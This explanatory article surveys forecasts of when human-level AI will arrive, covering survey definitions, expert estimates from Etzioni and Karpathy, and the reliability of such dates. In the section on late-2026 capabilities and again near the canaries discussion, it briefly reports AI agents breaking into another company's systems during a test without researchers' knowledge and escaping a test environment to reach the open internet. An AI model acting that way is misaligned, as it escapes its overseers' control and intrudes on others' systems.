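# Forecasting when human-level AI will arrive: expert estimates, the rule of doubling or tripling them, and why the dates are unreliable

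## What is being forecast and how a forecast is stated

Human-level AI, more commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is artificial intelligence that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, about as well as people do them. Researchers have been guessing when it will arrive since the 1950s, and their guesses, called timelines, have never agreed. The earliest expert survey listed in Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, dates from 1973. The British and American computer scientists in that survey were split between about twenty years, about fifty years and longer. Some early dates passed without human-level AI, and many people who hear a new estimate now double or triple the number of years as a rule of thumb.

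Doubling or tripling an estimate makes sense only if one knows what the estimate means. Forecasters give dates for different events and state them in forms that differ in meaning.

### The targets

Surveys of researchers mostly use the term "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI scientists in 2012 and 2013 and defined it as a machine that could do the work of "most human professions" at least as well as an ordinary person. Muehlhauser thought this definition was too vague to forecast and proposed numerical thresholds. The machine must be able to do 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, perform at least as well as the median person paid to do each job, need no more than six months of training, and cost at most 10,000 times as much as that person. Forecasters can change these thresholds to suit their question. For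 effects on the job market, he suggested 70% of occupations at human cost. For the danger of losing control of AI, he suggested a handful of occupations, such as AI research and computer security, with performance at least matching a 90th-percentile worker and no limit on cost. There is no reason to expect machines to meet all of these definitions in the same year.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues deliberately set a harder target in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first in a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. In their survey, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition replaces "most professions" with "every task" and requires the machine to be cheaper too. They pointed out that older surveys with an easier target should, other things equal, have produced earlier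 dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and gives the fuller wording. It tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore aspects of a task in which being human is itself the advantage, such as being accepted on a jury.

The same surveys asked other respondents a related question about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two events should be close together, yet researchers date them more than half a century apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment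 as well as capability. This misreads the question, which includes the same instruction to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

A more recent definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts and other forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute's post on the April and May 2026 round, defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the post instead requires "top human performance", a higher standard than the 90th percentile, on the vast majority of non-physical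 work tasks.

Some forecasters prefer a narrower milestone on the way to human-level AI. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses the "automated coder", which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) distinguishes this from AGI, which the group defines as "top-expert-dominating AI", a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

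A hypothetical system on sale in 2030 beats nine out of ten professionals at 95% of the desk work in every office occupation, but it has no body and costs twice as much to run as the people who now do that work. It would be AGI by the panel's main definition. A software company would very probably give up its engineers before it gave up this system, so it would also count as an automated coder. It would not be HLMI in the AI Impacts sense, because it costs more than human workers and cannot install the wiring in a house, which is one of the tasks on the survey's list. It would be further still from full automation of labour, because surgeons and truck drivers would still be working. Whether it meets Müller and Bostrom's definition is unclear, because that depends on whether "most human professions" are desk jobs. A forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no HLMI before 2060 could therefore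 both turn out to be right.

Machines may also be able to do the work before they are actually used for it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when it measurably affects the economy. Computer scientists usually forecast the first and economists the last, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major effect on jobs until 2045" need not conflict. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them.

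### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest forecast is a calendar year or a number of years from now. The number of years shrinks as time passes, even if the predicted date stays the same. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2016, their combined answers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2061. By December 2024 that year had become 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the newest survey. The remaining time fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. It fell by eight years because time had passed since 2016, and by another 19 because the predicted date moved earlier.

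A single year doesn't show how likely the forecaster thinks arrival is by then. To express their uncertainty, forecasters give a distribution, which assigns to each year t the probability F(t) that human-level AI will have arrived by then. For example, F(2040) = 0.3 means a 30% chance of arrival by 2040. F never falls as t increases, and the median year is the t at which it reaches 0.5. An interval is the range between two points on the same curve, often those at 25% and 75%, which enclose the middle half of the probability. For AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, Alexander gives a 25% chance of arrival by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The part of his interval before the median spans seven years, and the part after it spans eleven. This asymmetry is common because arrival cannot come before today but can come very late. In 2016 Muehlhauser gave a far wider interval, with a 70%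 chance that arrival was between 10 and 120 years away, and called even that unstable.

Charts of survey results often show another kind of interval, which readers easily mistake for this one. The band around the average curve in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey is a confidence interval for the average opinion of researchers. It is narrower than the band for 2022 because more people answered, not because respondents agreed more with one another or were surer of their own dates.

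"Ten years away" and "a 50% chance within ten years" are different claims, though people often use them interchangeably. Someone who says "ten years away" could mean the most likely year, the earliest plausible year or just "not soon". "A 50% chance within ten years" means that arrival is as likely after year ten as before it, which fixes only one point on the probability curve.

Two forecasters who both say "about ten years" can have very different expectations. Suppose the first thinks that in every year, if human-level AI does not exist yet, there is a 6.7% chance that it will arrive. The chance of ten years passing without it is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about 0.5, so her median is ten years. Her average wait is nearly fifteen years, and she leaves a 25% chance that it will not have arrived after twenty. The most likely single year is the next one. The second forecaster has the same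 median but puts 90% of his probability between years eight and twelve, and only 5% after that. If year thirteen ends without human-level AI, he has made a bad mistake, whereas she gave that outcome about a 40% chance.

Many published forecasts are also conditional, and the condition tends to be left out. The LEAP question has two steps. The median expert gave an 80% probability that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%. An unconditional probability of 50% requires a conditional probability of 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, which is reached between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. The Institute's own heading for the result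 omits the condition from the median and describes AGI as occurring "by 2050".

The event the panel forecast was more than half of the panelists agreeing that AGI exists, not the arrival of AGI itself. This lets the Institute settle the question by a vote, but it makes the answer a forecast about opinions. An earlier LEAP report presented a forecast of this kind as the probability of the event itself, and the Institute reworded it after readers objected, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

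Other conditions concern the course of history. Müller and Bostrom, and later AI Impacts in its HLMI question, told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The AI Futures Project went further in its August 2026 update and now forecasts only what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible and no government slows it. Its members admit that they had not been clear about this before and that they had been making different assumptions. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic publicly called for slower development and the head of OpenAI told staff that he was open to it, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. If companies or governments do slow down, a late arrival will count against anyone who repeated the date from a full-speed forecast without stating that assumption, but not against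 the forecast itself.

### Where the dates come from

Some dates are one person's judgement. Alexander lists his reasons, including the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete and the chance that AI will speed up its own development, but he doesn't use a formula to get from them to 2034. Muehlhauser noticed that when he changed someone's mind about a piece of their argument, their overall estimate rarely moved, and he suspected that the same might be true of his own.

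Other dates combine the judgements of many people, and the result depends on how they are combined. AI Impacts asks each respondent for three points on the curve, either by fixing the probabilities (10%, 50%, 90%) and asking for the years, or by fixing the years and asking for the probabilities. It fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averages the curves year by year. The average may not match anyone's opinion. If half the respondents were certain of 2035 and the other half certain of 2095, the average curve would jump to 50% in 2035 and stay there until 2095. So a wide spread in the combined forecast can mean that everyone is unsure, or that confident people disagree. LEAP instead reports the median expert's answer. Forecasting websites such as Metaculus pool the guesses of anyone who takes part, and use their own definitions of the target. Sarma and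 colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was roughly 2033.

A third group of dates comes from models fitted to trends. The modeller fits a growth curve to something measurable and extends it to the level that supposedly corresponds to the target. These dates are less objective than they look, because people choose the quantity, the curve and the finishing level. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project shared a model, but their median dates for the automated coder were mid-2028 and mid-2030. In August their colleague Brendan Halstead got from the model a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He judged these figures overconfident and published 60% and 80% instead.

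### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The strongest evidence concerns software. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeds four times out of five on programming tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In August Kokotajlo estimated that AI roughly doubles the speed of software engineers at the leading companies. The evidence behind his estimate ranges from a speedup of 1.04 times, at the bottom of a METR study that METR thought was biased downward, to 4 times in a survey of Anthropic's staff. He expects an automated coder to require a speedup of about 20 times. AI agents can also act together over long stretches. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it,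 and Insider.gr describes hundreds of agents coordinating to reach the open internet. For other office work, the best measurement is a year old. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI output on thousands of text-based tasks. By the third quarter of 2025, models succeeded on just over 70% of the tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and newer models very likely do better. The evidence on research is less settled. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) called the evidence on AI-assisted research automation mixed. The AI Futures Project has since cited preliminary results that put Anthropic's Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste, on tasks with checkable answers. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the age of AGI might be starting.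 None of these measurements covers physical work, which HLMI and full automation of labour both include.

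## Oren Etzioni's estimates and the argument from missing breakthroughs

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, has argued for more than ten years that human-level AI is a long way off. He was the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle set up by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Other forecasters give a median year, but Etzioni gives a period in which he thinks human-level AI will not arrive, and he declines to guess what happens after it. His estimate is a minimum, so anyone who doubles or triples it is multiplying a number he never offered as his best guess.

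### What he predicted, and what has come due

At a Seattle event in October 2015 about life in 2035, Etzioni said AI would not reach human-level understanding even within 20 years because the field's "rate of progress is slow", according to the technology news site GeekWire. He thought AI was improving more slowly than hardware and even than other software. He was more hopeful about particular uses of AI. Xconomy's *Artificial Intelligence, Today and in 2035, Still Not Human-Level Smart* records his prediction that by 2035 driving in Seattle would be a hobby, as hunting is now, rather than a way to commute. He expected machines to master problems that people can define precisely, but he didn't count that as human-level intelligence.

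Etzioni's best-known numbers come from a 2017 interview with Byron Reese on Gigaom's podcast *Voices in AI*. Neither man defined AGI exactly, though Etzioni spoke of programs that can match and exceed what people can do. He had no doubt that someone would eventually build AGI, because he thinks intelligence involves nothing beyond atoms and molecules. Reese said the estimates he had heard ranged from five to five hundred years. Etzioni offered thousand-to-one odds, $10,000 against $10, that AGI would not arrive within five years. If he meant that he would pay the $10,000 if AGI arrived, the bet breaks even at a probability of 10/10,010, or about 0.1%. He was also "very comfortable" ruling out the next 25 years. Beyond that, he couldn't say whether it would take fifty years, a hundred or more, and at another point he allowed for a thousand.

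The five years ended in 2022, and Etzioni was right. No system of that year came close to meeting any of the definitions that surveys use. But this is very little evidence of his skill as a forecaster, because someone who had given AGI a 5% chance by 2022 would have given the same outcome a 95% chance. The result favours Etzioni's 0.1% over that 5% by a factor of 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05. About fourteen independent results like this one would be needed to double the odds of his view relative to the other.

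The 25 years run until 2042, and the 20 years from his 2015 talk until 2035, so both predictions are still open. The 25-year claim is the riskier one. He attached no odds to it, and in the same answer he asked who could predict anything beyond "ten, twenty, thirty years", which is hard to reconcile with ruling something out for 25 years. AI researchers as a group now give even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, the year his period ends. Others expect something stronger much sooner. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article in the defence publication Defense One, Croxton (2026) reports that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as next year. Meta's chief AI officer has written that superintelligence "is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. These are also forecasts, so they don't show that Etzioni was wrong, but opinion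 has moved far since 2017, when he said he knew nobody in the field who disagreed with him about the next five years.

Etzioni's later remarks contain fewer numbers. In 2016 he told Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a scale of 50 or 100 years and more. In 2020 he spoke of "decades, maybe even centuries". By early 2026 he was a co-founder of Vercept, a company that makes AI agents. In an interview with GeekWire, he rejected Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman's claim that people are witnessing the birth of a new digital species, and said that agents are "still tools", though powerful ones. He added that "artificial reliability", one property they lack, was "still a ways off", but didn't say how many years it would take.

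### The argument from missing breakthroughs

Besides giving Reese odds, Etzioni argued that success on any number of narrow tasks doesn't add up to generality. He said generality will take several breakthroughs that are very hard to imagine today. Faster computers can't replace those breakthroughs, because even with an unlimited computer nobody would know how to build human-level AI. By this argument, human-level AI must be far off, and nobody can predict when it will arrive.

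Etzioni's view of narrow tasks came from his experience at the Allen Institute, which was building Aristo, a program that answers school science questions. Its score on fourth-grade questions had risen from about 20% to 60%, and to nearly 80% on the multiple-choice ones without diagrams. He did not think that improving Aristo to a twelfth-grade level would lead to AGI. Researchers had become good at picking a task, assembling training examples and building a model for it, but the finished program would still be unable to cross a street or tell a joke. The method also needed a great deal of data and a clear score, such as who won a game of Go. Conversation has no such score, and nobody can record millions of podcasts for practice.

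Language models avoided the scoring problem by learning to predict the next word, a task for which any text supplies the correct answer. Companies then train them further on people's ratings of whole replies, which gives a conversation a rough score. By 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 was doing surprisingly well on some language benchmarks without any training specific to them, as the philosopher John Etchemendy pointed out to Etzioni in *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), a conversation published by Stanford HAI.

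Etzioni was impressed by GPT-3's fluency but by little else about it. He compared the excitement with the reception of the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved theorems in mathematical logic and persuaded some people that human-level intelligence was close. He said GPT-3 could not understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does, and he wouldn't rely on it to take the SAT, the American university entrance test. Less than three years later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 on the SAT's reading and writing section and 700 on mathematics. By 2025 general-purpose models were succeeding on most of the text tasks that Mertens and colleagues tested, and nobody had built a separate system for each task. For work done in text, the gap between narrow and general systems has turned out to be much smaller than Etzioni's argument implied.

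He has a better case on reliability. In 2017 he complained that Aristo could answer a question correctly and then fail when someone reworded it slightly. He made almost the same complaint about agents in 2026, telling GeekWire that one request saves an hour and a half of work and a nearly identical one produces garbage. A system can fail this way and still have a high average score. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote by a Princeton researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, argues that the public tends to read rising benchmark scores as a sign that agents will soon take everyone's jobs, when factors other than capability also decide whether anyone can use an agent in practice. The speaker accepts that AI is advancing very rapidly in software engineering and in AI research. Etzioni's other example, crossing the street, needs a body or a vehicle, which a system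 does not gain by doing well on text tasks.

When Reese asked which breakthroughs were missing, Etzioni said that a machine would need an internal language for representing the gist of what it reads and sees, and that researchers didn't know what such a language would look like. Also in 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. These models form their own internal representations during training, which researchers still only partly understand. The representations are good enough for a model to summarise a long document or answer questions about a photograph. Perhaps this was one of Etzioni's breakthroughs and it took only a few years, or perhaps nobody needed to design the language he had in mind. Either way, an expert's inability to picture the solution was poor evidence that it was far off.

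Other breakthroughs may still be missing. Etzioni told Etchemendy that children can start using a word after hearing it once, whereas deep learning needs vastly more data. Etchemendy put GPT-3's training text at 57 billion times the words a person takes in over a lifetime, but he mixed up the units. The text came to about 570 gigabytes, which is closer to a hundred lifetimes' worth. That is still a large gap, and a machine that learned as efficiently as a child would be a real advance, but human-level AI may not need one. Etzioni himself said there might be another route to intelligence, since a Boeing 747 flies without being much like a bird.

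Etzioni's claim about an unlimited computer is harder to test, because nobody has one. Xconomy reports that in his 2015 talk he called AI "largely a software problem", and an ill-defined one. He said people could not even formulate tasks like writing a newspaper article or deciding whether to invest in a company in a way a machine could use. Language models now write passable newspaper articles, although nobody worked out a formula for a good one. Much of the improvement came from scale. GPT-3 was over a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and used largely the same design. Computing power has therefore improved AI more than Etzioni expected. He may still be right that it would never have been enough without new ideas, since later models also depend on new training methods. But even if he is, we learn little about the date, because researchers keep having new ideas while computers get faster.

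The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. If three breakthroughs are missing and they come at random, one every ten years on average, the expected number in 25 years is m = 2.5, and the chance of at least three is 1 − e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2), or about 46%. If six are missing, the chance of getting all six is about 4%. Etzioni gave neither the number of missing breakthroughs nor their rate, so his premises are compatible with both results. They support his refusal to name a date much better than they support his confidence about the first 25 years.

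*Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Etzioni by the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gives a famous example of an eminent scientist making this kind of mistake. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the prospect of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Within 24 hours Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that the people closest to a problem may not foresee a solution even a day before someone finds it. One case can't show how often this happens, though, and plenty of hoped-for breakthroughs never came.

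### The 2016 poll of AAAI fellows

Dafoe and Russell were replying to an article in MIT Technology Review, in which Etzioni had used a poll to argue that most experts did not see AI as a threat to humanity. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had sent the poll on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, researchers it honours for sustained contributions to the field. The poll quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and its only question was when "we" would achieve it. Superintelligence is a harder target than human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results for the 80 fellows who replied (41%).

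| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of replies | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and took the 92.5% who chose the last two answers to be unworried. Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was very worried. As he and Dafoe pointed out, Etzioni hadn't asked about danger. Bostrom had, in his survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also denied that the two surveys disagreed about dates. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had given a date more than 25 years away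 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, and Bostrom thought they gave too little weight to late arrival. Etzioni could just as well have reported from his own poll that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

Dafoe and Russell were right about this. A person can expect a danger in forty years and want to start work on it now, as many people do with climate change. The answer bands also hid how likely each fellow thought an earlier arrival was. A fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would still have ticked "more than 25 years", because that was the likelier outcome, and so would a fellow who expected it in the year 3000. The poll shows that few of the fellows who replied thought superintelligence was more likely than not by 2041, but not that the rest would have ruled it out, as Etzioni did for AGI a year later.

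In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He defended the poll as unique data and said of the remaining disagreement that "time will tell".

### The canaries

By 2020 Etzioni had tired of arguing about dates. If one person says that AI is a long way off and another says that it could happen in five years, he told Etchemendy, neither can prove it. In a second article for MIT Technology Review he proposed looking for warning signs instead, which he called canaries, after the birds that miners took underground because they collapsed from bad air before people did. As long as the canaries were alive, people could treat superintelligence as hypothetical. He did not count victories at games such as Go, because he credited them to the human teams who had framed the problem. He also excluded the full Turing test, in which a person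 converses with a machine and cannot tell that it isn't human, because a machine that passed it would already be at human level and the warning would come too late. He chose four earlier signs, and in October 2020 he said that none had appeared.

**Machines that formulate their own learning problems.** Someone learning to drive decides to learn, makes a plan, notices that the parking angle was wrong and works on that. In machine learning, people do all of this, and the machine does only what Etzioni called the last mile, finding statistical patterns in the data. AI systems now do part of the rest, such as writing and running machine-learning experiments, and the AI Futures Project has cited preliminary results in which one model matched human experts in research taste. But people chose the questions in those tests, so this sign has appeared only in part. A system that decided for itself what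 it needed to learn, and then learned it, would go further.

**Self-driving cars.** Etzioni would count this sign only when cars drive as well as people do. Waymo has sold rides in cars with nobody at the wheel since 2020, first around Phoenix and by 2025 in several other American cities. From its own analyses, Waymo reports fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same places. The cars keep to areas the company has prepared, and remote staff advise them when they are stuck. The sign has arguably appeared within those areas, but not by the standard of a licensed driver, who can also drive in an unfamiliar town.

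An AI doctor would have to interview patients, weigh complications, consult colleagues and cope with surprises about as well as a human doctor. In a study that Google published in 2025, specialists rated its AMIE system above primary-care doctors on most measures of a consultation. The consultations took place by text chat, with actors as patients. The study tested the interview and the diagnosis, but not the physical examination or much of the rest of the job.

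AI has passed **limited Turing tests** by a wide margin, or at least the ones Etzioni described. He had told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa didn't know. His question is modelled on the Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader must work out what "it" refers to. A commenter on one reply to the article noted that GPT-2 had already raised the best language-model score on these from 63% to 71%, against about 92% for people. Later models closed the gap. Etzioni's stated sign was a substantive dialogue on a rich topic, which any leading chatbot can now hold. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, people chatted for five minutes with a human and with GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to play a character. They picked the model as the human 73% of the time.

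So one of the four signs has clearly appeared and the others have partly appeared. It is hard to say how this should change the date, because a warning sign can move a forecast only if one knows roughly how long before the event it comes, and Etzioni gave no interval for any of them. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, a LessWrong post from the time, argued that although Etzioni had presented his signs as an empirical alternative to speculation, picking them meant guessing which technologies would come in what order, with no historical data to go on.

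The LessWrong writer agreed that human-level AI would be close once machines could formulate their own learning problems, do a doctor's whole job or hold a substantive dialogue, but asked why anyone should wait for that before preparing. Etzioni had promised "ample time" after the first of these signs to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. If the signs appear only when human-level AI is near, there may not be enough time, because the preparation could take many years. The writer compared waiting to refusing to fund pandemic preparation until a local outbreak has begun to spread. Etzioni thought that preparing for improbable catastrophes was a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. The writer answered that people fasten seatbelts and insure their houses against events less likely than the early arrival of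 human-level AI.

Later events support the objection. AI systems passed the limited Turing tests within about five years of the article, and basic controls on AI were still in dispute in 2026. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. In *Etzioni on AI*, Etzioni (2026) describes a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark in which they disagreed about whether to blame rogue AI or human error. They agreed that AI systems should get only the access they need and that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves.

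## Andrej Karpathy's ten years and the argument from reliability

Unlike Etzioni, Andrej Karpathy gives a date for human-level AI, which he expects in about ten years. Karpathy helped found OpenAI, led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, and later started an education company. He explained his estimate in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He thinks people can solve the remaining problems. Much of his argument for a long wait is that a system that usually works is still far from one that people can depend on.

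### What would take a decade

AI companies had promoted 2025 as the year of agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own instead of only answering questions. Karpathy thought "the decade of agents" was more accurate. He used coding agents every day, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and found them extremely impressive. But he used "agent" to mean something one would hire, like an employee or an intern. He said nobody could hire agents that way yet because they weren't intelligent enough, handled too few kinds of input, couldn't operate a computer well, and didn't remember what people told them.

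Continual learning is researchers' term for the ability to keep learning on the job. A language model starts every session from the same state. Whatever the user tells it goes into its context window, the text it can use at that moment, and is gone in the next session. People seem to move some of each day's experience into long-term memory while they sleep, and Karpathy said that models have no equivalent step. Patel asked whether continual learning might emerge on its own if training rewarded models for remembering across sessions, and Karpathy doubted it.

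The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thought the problem was smaller than Patel or Karpathy supposed. In principle one can put everything into the context window, and he thought developers had done remarkably little to improve on that. Two months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel still considered the problem a serious obstacle. He argued that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company, which AI systems have no robust and efficient way to learn.

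Karpathy's ten years do not have an entirely clear referent. In the interview, he gave the figure for the hireable agent. He defines AGI as OpenAI originally did, as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a human. That includes physical work, which he expects machines to take over some time after digital work. If the digital agent arrives in 2035, AGI by this definition should arrive later. But after the interview he wrote on X that ten years should be "a very bullish timeline for AGI", as Fortune (2025) reported, so he seems to use the same number for both.

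Several replies focused on this point. Mowshowitz said that a decade "seems like an eternity" for useful agents but is a less strange estimate for full AGI. In a blog post named after the interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) agreed that agents able to replace a person would not arrive in 2025, but said that coding agents that use software tools in a loop were already here. Miessler (2025), in *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, objected to using OpenAI's old definition of AGI and to judging language models alone, because companies build whole systems around them.

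### The march of nines

Karpathy describes turning a demonstration into a product as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, the second is 99%, the third is 99.9%, and each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. Going from 90% to 99% removes nine failures in every hundred attempts, while going from 99% to 99.9% removes fewer than one for about the same effort. Someone who watches a demonstration that works 90% of the time could easily think the work is nearly done when most of it remains.

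Small differences in reliability matter a lot in long tasks. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failure ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then p^n.

| Success per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Task length with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 1 in 38,000 | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 steps |
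| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,931 steps |

The last column is less discouraging than Karpathy's phrase. Each added nine lets an agent manage tasks ten times as long, so if every nine takes the same amount of work, steady effort makes task length grow exponentially. Karpathy guessed that his team at Tesla added two or three nines in five years. At that rate, each nine takes 20 to 30 months, and the length of manageable tasks would double every six to nine months.

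An agent is also more likely to finish a long task if it can notice and fix its own mistakes. If it fixes nine mistakes out of ten, a success rate of 99% per step becomes in effect 99.9%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If it fixes only half, the chance is 61%. It can also retry the whole task. Five independent attempts at a task with a 37% success rate will produce at least one good result about 90% of the time, though the agent needs a reliable test to identify it. An agent can therefore gain a nine of reliability without making fewer mistakes, provided it can recognise them and they do no lasting harm.

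Real failures are often not independent, though. When Karpathy wrote nanochat, a small chatbot program of about 8,000 lines, he left out a standard component for coordinating eight processors and wrote his own. The coding agents kept trying to put the standard one back. Retrying does little to fix a mistake like this, because the agent will probably repeat it. But if mistakes cluster in a few tasks, an agent's success rate on the rest is higher than its average. In the extreme case, an agent fails at every step of one task in a hundred and never fails in the other ninety-nine. Its success rate per step is 99%, as in the second row of the table, but it finishes 99% of its tasks instead of 37%.

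Getting a date from the march of nines requires knowing how many nines agents have, how many they need and how long each one takes. Karpathy didn't give the first two. At Tesla's rate, ten years would add four to six nines, which is far more reliability than people expect of an intern. Two more nines would take three to five years. The rate is also uncertain, because even if every nine takes the same amount of work, more people and computers can do that work in less time.

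### How far the self-driving analogy carries

Karpathy said he gets many of his intuitions from self-driving cars. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014 an early Waymo car took him around Palo Alto without a mistake, and he thought the technology was very close. More than ten years later he told Patel it was nowhere near done. He said that Waymo's cars were very few and uneconomical, and that the company had partly moved the driver out of sight by relying on remote staff, though he admitted that he didn't know the specifics of its system. He will consider the problem solved only when people no longer need a driving licence.

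He expects a long gap between demonstration and product wherever failure can do serious harm, which includes software as well as driving. Although most software doesn't kill anyone when it fails, Karpathy pointed out that a mistake can leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people, and he called the possible harm almost unbounded. Patel added that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years, whereas an agent that writes code all day would produce seven years' worth of output much sooner, so at the same error rate it would cause trouble more often.

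Patel also gave reasons to expect faster progress than with self-driving cars. Much of the work on those cars went into getting them to recognise what was around them and cope with the unexpected. He suggested that language models already have much of this ability, so using one in a new field might be like taking an existing self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of it they had, because the models were still fallible and had many gaps. He agreed more readily about cost. Someone has to build every extra robotaxi, while another copy of a program costs little to run, and he granted that bits are "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world.

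The most important difference is probably that programmers can test software before anyone relies on it. They can run an agent's code in isolation and return to the previous version if it fails, but a car gets only one attempt at each junction. Self-correction is therefore much more useful in programming than in driving, and coding agents can be useful with far fewer nines. The analogy with driving is stronger when an agent moves money, handles private data or works on live systems, because mistakes may then be impossible to undo. Law, insurance and public hostility will probably also cause delays. People have put traffic cones on Waymo cars, and Karpathy expects other kinds of AI to meet similar hostility.

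### What the ten years rests on

When Patel asked why a decade and not one year or fifty, Karpathy said he was relying on intuition. He had spent about 15 years in AI, watching how people's predictions turned out. The remaining problems seemed solvable but difficult, and if he averaged it out, "it just feels like a decade to me". He gave no probability or range, so the number could be a median or just a round figure.

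Karpathy also expects AGI to arrive gradually rather than on a particular day. When asked how to chart progress towards it, he was tempted to reject the question because he sees AI as a continuation of ordinary computing. In call centres, for example, he expects AI systems to handle 80% of the work and pass the other 20% to people, who will each supervise several systems. Someone who expects such gradual change has no strong reason to choose 2035 over 2032 or 2040.

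In OpenAI's early years, Karpathy worked on an agent that used web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent got rewards too rarely to learn anything, and he now thinks researchers had to build language models first. He thinks the field's earlier enthusiasm for game-playing agents was a similar mistake. Because he has seen researchers, himself included, pursue agents too early, he suspects that they may still be missing some of what agents need.

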